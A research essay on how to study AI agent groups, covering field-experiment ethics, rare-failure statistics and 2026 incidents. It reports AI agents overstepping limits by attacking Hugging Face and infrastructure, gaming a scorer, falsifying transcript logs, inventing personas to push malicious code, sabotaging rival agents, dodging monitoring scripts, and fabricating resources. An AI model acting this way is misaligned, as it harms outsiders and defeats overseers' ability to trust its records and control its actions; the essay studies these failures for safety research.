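
*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025) condemns the Zurich experiment but argues for experiments that are open about what they do. For agents on a live platform, this would mean getting in touch with the platform or a community's moderators first to ask, and stating on each agent's profile that it belongs to a study and how to reach the researchers. The label may change how others respond, but researchers can measure that. Oda and colleagues compared apparent humans with apparent bots, and found that the label clearly affected private replies but had little consistent effect on how much people posted. If a study needs to hide its hypothesis, researchers can withhold the details from people who know that they are in an experiment, as Project Deal did.

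Spending and action limits should apply to the whole group of agents as well as to each one, because thirteen agents that each respect a platform's limit can still flood a small community. They should also limit the burden on others. Besides message limits, Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can pass a message on and quarantining anything that appears to be spreading. Agents with email need a restricted list of recipients, or a person who approves each message to an outsider. These limits affect the results, so researchers should report when an agent reached one. Otherwise, readers may think the agent chose to end a conversation that a limit cut off.

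A stopping rule specifies, before the study begins, which events will end it and who can end it. Researchers might stop, for example, if an agent contacts anyone outside the study, if another owner complains, or if costs to others pass a set amount. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and the owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. A rule that included a quick look at the logs might have saved the agent, though in doubtful cases stopping unnecessarily usually does less damage than letting a harm continue.

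Switching off the agents is only part of the clean-up. In the same laboratory, agents answered simple requests by starting background programs with no end point, which would have kept running after the conversation ended. Researchers should check the machines directly rather than ask the agents, since one agent had reported deleting a message that was still there. Researchers can remove their own posts and accounts, but not what other people's agents have saved in memory. For that material, the best they can do is post a correction where the original appeared and tell the agents' owners which accounts were involved, so that the owners can delete it. If nobody could reach those owners afterwards, a closed copy of the platform is a better place for the test.

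## Incidents and rare events as evidence

The safeguards on a live experiment, such as spending limits and stopping rules, also keep researchers from seeing the worst outcomes. Even without those limits, most planned studies are too small to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions probably won't happen during a one-week trial with thirteen agents, but it could happen every day on a large platform. Much of what researchers know about such failures therefore comes from unplanned incidents.

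A study in which nothing goes wrong still provides some information. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no failures occur in n independent observations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 observations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. On a platform with a million interactions a day, that would mean 300 daily failures. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level would take about three million observations without a failure.

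Dependence between agents weakens the result further. If the 10,000 observations come from 100 communities of 100 agents, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 917 and the upper limit rises to roughly 0.33%. This figure is only a rough guide because the correction is meant for averages rather than rare events. If failures affect whole communities at once, the study has only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3%. If a failure would involve everyone on the platform, the whole study is a single observation. The approximation fails at that sample size, but the exact formula gives a limit of 95%, so seeing no failures rules out almost nothing.

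### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

To learn from an incident, investigators build a timeline from logs and test rival explanations against it. They also look for cases where the same conditions did no harm, because otherwise they may mistake a common condition for a cause. For example, if the agents in an accident shared a file store, but so did agents in thousands of uneventful runs, the store can't be the whole explanation.

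The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a good model for using incidents as evidence because investigators had unusually complete records. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used audit data that identified the account behind every trade in a major futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The data covered the day of the crash and the three days before it.

According to a timeline published by the staff of two US regulators in September 2010, an investment company's program began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all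 trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The regulators also noted that the same company had sold as many contracts in one day during the previous year without causing a crash. It had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the sale had taken over five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on the day of the crash. This suggests that the way the company sold mattered more than the amount.

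Kirilenko and colleagues made a similar comparison for the high-frequency traders and found that they traded in the same way when prices fell as they had on the preceding days. Those days had no crash, so this behaviour was not enough to cause one. It may still have made the crash worse, because a strategy that is harmless when there are plenty of buyers can speed up a fall when there are few.

Even with these records, the cause of the crash remained in dispute. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the large seller accounted for less than 9% of trading while its program ran, and that more than half of its sales came after prices had started to rise again. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. But he had switched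 off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on other days when no crash followed. Investigators can use audit data to establish who traded and when, but not how prices would have moved if one of the sellers had not traded.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered that they could use it to leave one another messages. Hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

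OpenAI published a technical report in August with a detailed timeline. The company's agents had first used the store as a message board two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some used the store to reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw activity on the board and forbidden internet access |
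| 26–27 June | Agents in a security test took control of the store | Responders linked an alert to an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use made the store fail | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Agents created a new board | OpenAI had restarted its security tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents shared exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
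| 19–21 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect its agents to the attack and disclose this |

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the period from 7 to 13 July. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

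Their investigation shows how much a reconstruction depends on the available records. By their second visit to OpenAI they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. To check how complete the full collection was, they tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 random messages from the board, and succeeded for 99.

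Some of the logs in the larger set were also unreliable. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsified steps. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful falsifications. They also had to rely on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

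The accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already found the answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. An automated classifier labeled the primary motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, though Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also gives weight to the agents' beliefs about scoring, but adds that these beliefs were wrong because the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

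Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to explanations that focus on the agents, and argue that investigators should look instead at the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. The timeline supports them, since OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June and the test continued. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. But contact between agents could still have contributed to the incident, because a company's choices can determine whether agents meet and what happens when they do.

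The attack is an unusual case for field research because it happened during a company's test but harmed outsiders who had no part in it. All the agents belonged to that company, so the incident provides little evidence about agents with different principals.

### Mythos 5 and the UK's test runs

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs that tested seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks disabled. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

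In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

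AISI had better information than OpenAI's investigators about cases in which nothing went wrong. It reviewed all 122 runs, which contained over 212,000 messages according to The Record, so it could report that 112 runs had no unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, so this rate is not a reliable estimate of how often one Mythos 5 agent would take such actions alone. AISI says that most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single sustained line of activity. An agent that inherits a working account from an earlier agent is partly continuing that agent's run.

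Comparing runs that started before the messages appeared with later runs could help show how much the messages mattered, but the task itself would complicate the comparison. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without breaking the rules, although agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. The five models with no unauthorised actions had a total of only 44 runs. Even if those runs were independent and the models equally safe, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on their rate of unauthorised actions at almost 7%.

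### Did the group make its members worse?

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that being in a swarm made the OpenAI agents' misbehaviour worse. Agents joined in because others had already started, and used this as a justification. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". Others received methods they might not have found alone.

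The Foundation cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been unusually willing to join an attack. If so, the board could have gathered agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

In OpenAI's data, this selection was strong. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Some agents had also broken rules without help. On 13 May, one used someone else's exposed password on Hugging Face to look for a file it needed.

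Selection explains which agents were on the board, but not why hundreds of them changed their target within hours. When one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most of these agents had already been on the board for hours, working on other ways to cheat. This timing is good evidence that one agent's message changed what others did.

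The messages could have done this by providing information or by persuasion. Learning of a working method makes an attack more attractive even to an agent that doesn't care what its peers think. There is also some evidence of persuasion. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Messages could also restrain agents. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea.

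A controlled comparison could separate these explanations. Researchers would set up many sealed copies of the test, each with the same mix of models, tasks and time limits, and imitation outside systems for agents to attack. They would then assign each copy at random to one of three conditions:

1. Agents have no message board.
2. Agents see a board with technical findings only.
3. Agents see the same findings, along with messages in which others announce plans, give orders and report taking part.

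Every agent in the second and third conditions would see the board at a set time, whether or not it had looked for one, so agents could not select themselves into seeing it. If 20% of agents attacked outside systems in the first condition, 50% in the second and 70% in the third, information would account for 30 percentage points of the increase and persuasion for another 20. If the three rates were equal, the group had only brought together agents that would have attacked anyway. The test should include solvable tasks, because the board might affect only agents that are stuck.

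Existing records allow a weaker comparison. OpenAI could compare agents that found the board with agents that never did but had the same tasks, model and time limit. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had selected their transcripts by searching for contact with the board or signs of the attack. Their data also include 20 hours with no known board, from the first runs on the evening of 7 July to the first messages the next afternoon. Behaviour in that period is a possible solo baseline, although agents that have just started a task are less likely to be desperate than agents that have been stuck for days.

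Outsiders can't run the full experiment with the model that led the attack because OpenAI has restricted access to it. Even Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it.

### Which incidents become evidence

Before an incident can become evidence, someone has to notice it and then disclose it. The number of known incidents is therefore

known incidents = interactions × failure rate × share noticed × share disclosed

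Usually only the number of known incidents is public. Ten known incidents could come from a thousand interactions or a billion, and people may have noticed nearly every failure or almost none. A rise in the count may mean that agents have become more dangerous, that there are more of them, or that people have started to look for incidents. The Record described AISI's announcement as the third major disclosure in three weeks of agents affecting real systems during tests, after those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing might reflect more capable models, but one announcement also gives other organisations a reason to check their own logs. AISI is now auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

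The incidents that people notice are probably not typical either. OpenAI investigated its package store in early July because the agents had used it so heavily that it failed. An agent triggered AISI's alert by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents that coordinated with fewer messages, or through an ordinary website, might have gone unnoticed in both places.

These gaps carry over into public incident databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor whose entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is based on a news article. An incident that no journalist writes about is unlikely to appear in a database compiled this way. Official investigators may be able to demand records that companies would not publish. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries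 into the OpenAI case by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

Laws that require companies to report incidents should make disclosure depend less on their goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports should give the authorities dates and basic descriptions of severe incidents, including some that companies would have preferred to keep quiet.

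They would not help with incidents that nobody has discovered, and they would probably miss many early warnings. As enacted, California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The note that one agent left for others in May 2026 was the first sign of what became the attack on Hugging Face, but it would hardly have qualified. The attack itself might not have qualified either, since it injured no one. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after making the connection, so neither deadline would have sped up that announcement.

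The two state reporting duties fall only on developers, so a person whose agent causes trouble on a social network does not have to report it, and neither does a foreign government institute such as AISI. California's law exempts individual reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised annual summaries, which are unlikely to contain the logs needed to reconstruct an incident. Neither duty requires a developer to state how many agents ran under similar conditions without causing harm. AISI could report that 10 of 122 runs went wrong because it knew how many it had started. Researchers could estimate a comparable rate from the state reports only if developers also counted their uneventful runs.

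## Whether findings transfer between laboratory, field and newer models

Even a carefully counted incident rate describes particular models in a particular setting. AISI's rate came from seven models doing one kind of task, and companies may soon run other models on other work. A finding transfers if it also holds for agents or settings that the researchers did not study.

A laboratory result may not transfer to the field because the laboratory lacks the field's owners, histories and mix of models. A result from one platform may not hold on another with different rules. The low reciprocity on Moltbook, for example, may partly depend on that site's instruction files. A result can also become outdated when a new generation of models arrives, even if the platform and tasks stay the same.

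Claims that something can happen transfer more easily than claims about how often it happens. One example in the new setting is enough to show that agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another there. The claim that most such conflicts end by force is much easier to overturn.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested both claims in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in deployment, though it doesn't say how often that behaviour occurred. In each episode, three agents running on the same model had to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. All three could change the machine that held the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic gave the agents four hours per episode and ran 120 episodes per model.

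With every model tested, agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. In 98% of Mythos 5 runs, all three agents agreed to a truce. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But a truce between agents isn't always what their principals would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers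 abandoned their instructions. One agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its language.

A rate of 98% is about 118 of the 120 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate probably lies between 94% and 99.5%. That range applies only to repeats of this scenario with this model, so it can't be used to predict how Mythos 5 agents would settle a dispute over a calendar or a budget.

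Suppose a researcher had recorded real conflicts among Opus 4.6 agents in the spring of 2026 and found the same pattern as in Anthropic's runs. By August, when Anthropic published its results, those records would still have been a good guide to how conflicts among Mythos 5 agents start, but a poor guide to how they end. It would still have made sense to take the obvious precaution of not giving agents with different instructions full control of the same machine.

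The old rates would also have stayed relevant wherever people still ran the old model. If the field researcher had reported results separately for each model, others could have reweighted them as the mix changed. Say that 60% of conflicts among older agents end by force and 2% of those among newer ones. On a platform where 30% of conflicts involve only older agents and the rest only newer ones, the overall rate would be

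0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2% = 19.4%

This calculation leaves out conflicts between old and new agents. Anthropic's experiment did not test these, because every run used three copies of one model. Every agent must agree to a truce, so one Opus 4.6 agent might be enough to prevent it.

Newer models did not improve in every respect. Agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most changes. Tracking only the share of merged changes would have shown steady progress and missed that the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview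 agents had almost stopped working together.

### The same models in other company

Sonnet 4.6 behaved much better in a different laboratory study. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and rules against theft, violence and arson. The agents in the town run entirely on Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes, and all ten survived. Ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents that started from identical conditions all died within four days.

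The peaceful town doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because its crime count covered only punches, thefts and arson, and nobody had given its agents incompatible orders. But a reader who knew only one study would have badly misjudged how Sonnet 4.6 agents behaved in the other.

The fifth town mixed agents running on four different models, and three of its ten agents survived. Akkil and colleagues report that agents behaved differently there than in towns where every agent ran on the same model. They give figures for one representative run per town but say that repeated runs showed the same broad pattern. If the result holds up, it is a serious problem for single-model laboratory tests, because most field populations are mixed.

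### Agents that recognise a test

Laboratory results may also fail to transfer if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that doing so changes their behaviour.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each of the three companies' closed models, the newest scored highest. The researchers asked the question outright, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of everyday awareness. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more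 like real use, so such scores partly reflect writing style.

Ordinary safety tests are especially easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own records. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 seemed to base most of these judgments on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

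It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment test results. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness had little effect. The effect is probably large for some models and tests and negligible for others, so researchers have to measure it each time.

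A model that knows it is being tested may behave better because someone is watching or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they knew they were in a test.

If newer models recognise tests more reliably, some of the rise in truces across model generations could reflect better recognition instead of better handling of conflict. Anthropic gives no measure of test awareness for this experiment. The early sabotage by Mythos 5 agents would be surprising if they were behaving well because they suspected a test, and one Mythos Preview agent hesitated to lock others out because doing so was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Neither observation is conclusive, because agents that expected no real consequences might also have begun with sabotage.

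Models may guess the purpose of group simulations even more easily than that of single-model tests. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions a review of 576 simulations in which models could guess the purpose of the research about 65% of the time. Some of the group effects disappeared or reversed when the reviewers reran the simulations, but the report doesn't establish that this was because the models had guessed the purpose.

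A published study can also affect later models. Developers train models on text from the web, so a future model may have learned from Anthropic's account of the conflict, including the truces. Agents running on that model might then make peace in this scenario without being any better at handling others. This can't explain the Mythos 5 result, because Anthropic published its account after the test. Classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma have had the same problem for years, because many textbooks discuss them.

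Agents with web access can find leaked answers even without such training. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 answers in a multi-agent run of BrowseComp, a test of web research, as unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Researchers can't easily remove a study from a model that has already trained on it, but they can keep some versions of a scenario unpublished. If a new model does much better on the published version than on an equally difficult unpublished one, it has probably learned the scenario itself.

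### Properties instead of scenarios

One response to these problems is to study the properties of agents that produce the outcomes, rather than relying on whole scenarios. These include how well an agent models what others want, whether it keeps commitments even when doing so is against its interests, whether it follows norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers first establish how a property affects what happens in a group, then measure how much of it each new model has. In the GovSim fishing game, for instance, groups managed their resource more sustainably when agents considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

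This approach lets a researcher test one property in many small, varied tasks, which are easier to disguise as ordinary work than a staged conflict. It also helps to separate inclination from skill. Agents that never cheat one another in a simulation may be cooperative, or they may be too inept to cheat, and only cooperativeness would be reassuring about the next generation of models.

Anthropic suspects that its result comes from differences in how consistently models consider other agents' goals. Comparing models would give only weak evidence for this, because newer models do better at most things, so almost any skill that has improved over the past year will seem to predict truces. A stronger test would vary this consistency within one model. Researchers could tell half of the groups that other agents may have conflicting instructions, give the rest an equally long but irrelevant message,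 and compare how their conflicts end.

The approach needs the right list of properties, and its predictions could be wrong if one is missing. A property may also appear in one group but not another, as the mixed town suggests. So researchers still need whole scenarios and field data to check whether the properties predict what groups do.

### What the AI Village has shown

Researchers can also leave agents running in an open setting and watch what happens as models change. The longest-running example is the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest started in April 2025. Its agents each have a computer, internet access and a shared group chat, and they pursue goals such as raising money for charity. By the end of 2025 it had hosted 19 models and set 16 goals (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). It is closer to a live laboratory than to a field experiment, the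 term its staff use, because they choose the agents and the goals.

In the Village, a false belief can spread through a group and survive correction. When agents were organising an event, one running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. In another case, the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool that the agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as an endorsement and eventually told others that Heifer used the tool to check over 100 million people.

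The Village also provides evidence about how model generations differ, because its models change while the setting stays similar. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly abandoned its goals and invented resources, while GPT-5.2 had not done either. Kozobarich expects more such improvement, but doubts that better models alone will stop groups from mistaking agreement for evidence.

Agents in open settings can still suspect that they are being tested, however. By late 2025, agents in the Village more often assumed that they were in training or a test, even though the people receiving their emails were real. One agent running on Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation".

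The Village's main weakness is its lack of controls. It runs one copy of each model with one continuous memory, so observers can't tell whether a behavior is typical of the model or a product of that copy's history. For example, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as software faults, and from then on expected more of them. A fresh copy might never have developed this pattern. Tekofsky therefore describes the Village's events as existence proofs, not controlled measurements.

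A repeat of the charity goal illustrates the problem. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, with much more capable models. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to lower public interest. The staff had closed the chat to humans, who had been the main donors, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Running some of the 2025 models in a separate group under the 2026 conditions would have helped separate the effect of the models from that of the other changes, though ruling out luck would have required several groups of each kind.

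The Village's staff have run a few comparisons. In a contest to play as many games as possible, agents that shared information copied one another's choices and scored higher, while agents without the group chat stuck with the first game they tried. Single agents given some of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. Binksmith announced in *How the AI Village works* that the project has released over a year of its records to researchers, so others can now look for patterns too.

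### A paired design

Studies of properties and open settings would both be more useful if researchers made predictions that could turn out to be wrong. A paired design does this by testing a group of agents in the laboratory and then observing the same kind of group in use:

1. Choose a population of agents in use and a few outcomes, such as the share of conflicts that end by force, and fix the rules for counting them.
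2. Build a similar population in the laboratory and run it with and without contact between agents.
3. Record a prediction for each outcome, with a range, before anyone sees the field data.
4. Observe the agents in use and apply the same counting rules.
5. Score the predictions, and compare them with the simple forecast that nothing has changed since the last round.
6. Repeat when models change, keeping some older models in the laboratory as a reference.

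A convenient way to score a prediction is to divide the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. If the laboratory predicts that 4% of conflicts will end by force and the field rate is 10%, the prediction is off by a factor of 2.5. If the rate was 40% with the previous models, a simple forecast that it would stay the same is off by a factor of 4, so the laboratory test was still worth running. To score a predicted interaction effect, researchers also need a comparison group in the field, ideally one chosen at random.

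OpenAI has done something similar for single models. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a new model write another. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways after release. For GPT-5.4, they froze the predictions before looking at how the model had behaved in use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming no change, because many rates had barely changed. The largest error was 21-fold, for using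 a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but it occurred in 35.2.

The researchers then investigated their errors by having GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations. Any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. This accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. The same check would help in a study of groups, where an error could come from the wrong mix of agents, the wrong platform rules or an unrealistic task.

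Replaying old conversations is not enough for groups, though, because if a new model changes the first message in an exchange between two agents, the second agent's recorded reply no longer fits. Researchers would have to rerun the whole group's interaction, and small differences could add up over hundreds of messages. Recruiting a field population may be easier. In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent to a four-week trial, Huxiu reports. The agents suggested 572 meetings between residents, and both people accepted in 147 cases. A laboratory team could have tried to predict that acceptance rate beforehand.

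OpenAI has also used field evidence to improve laboratory tests. After incidents with a long-running model, it paused the model's internal use and built tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Because OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

Laboratory tests would be sufficient for the outcomes measured if they met three conditions. Their predictions would have to stay within a margin set in advance, say a factor of two, across several platforms and generations of models. The predictions would also have to beat the simple forecast when rates changed, and field observers would have to find no serious kind of group failure that the laboratory had missed. A few successes would not be enough, because the true rate of misses could still be as high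 as 26% after ten independent rounds without a miss, and about 10% after thirty. Even then, the result would not cover very rare failures. OpenAI's method, for example, can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

In each round, researchers should make two laboratory predictions, one using a standard group of agents and one using a group that copies the mix of models and instructions measured in the field. If the standard group's predictions are just as accurate, researchers can do without most field studies of those outcomes. If only the copied group's predictions are accurate, researchers still need field studies to find out which agents are in use, but they can estimate the outcomes in the laboratory. If both predictions keep missing in the same direction by a similar factor, researchers can correct for the error. If the errors follow no pattern, only field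 observation will give usable rates.
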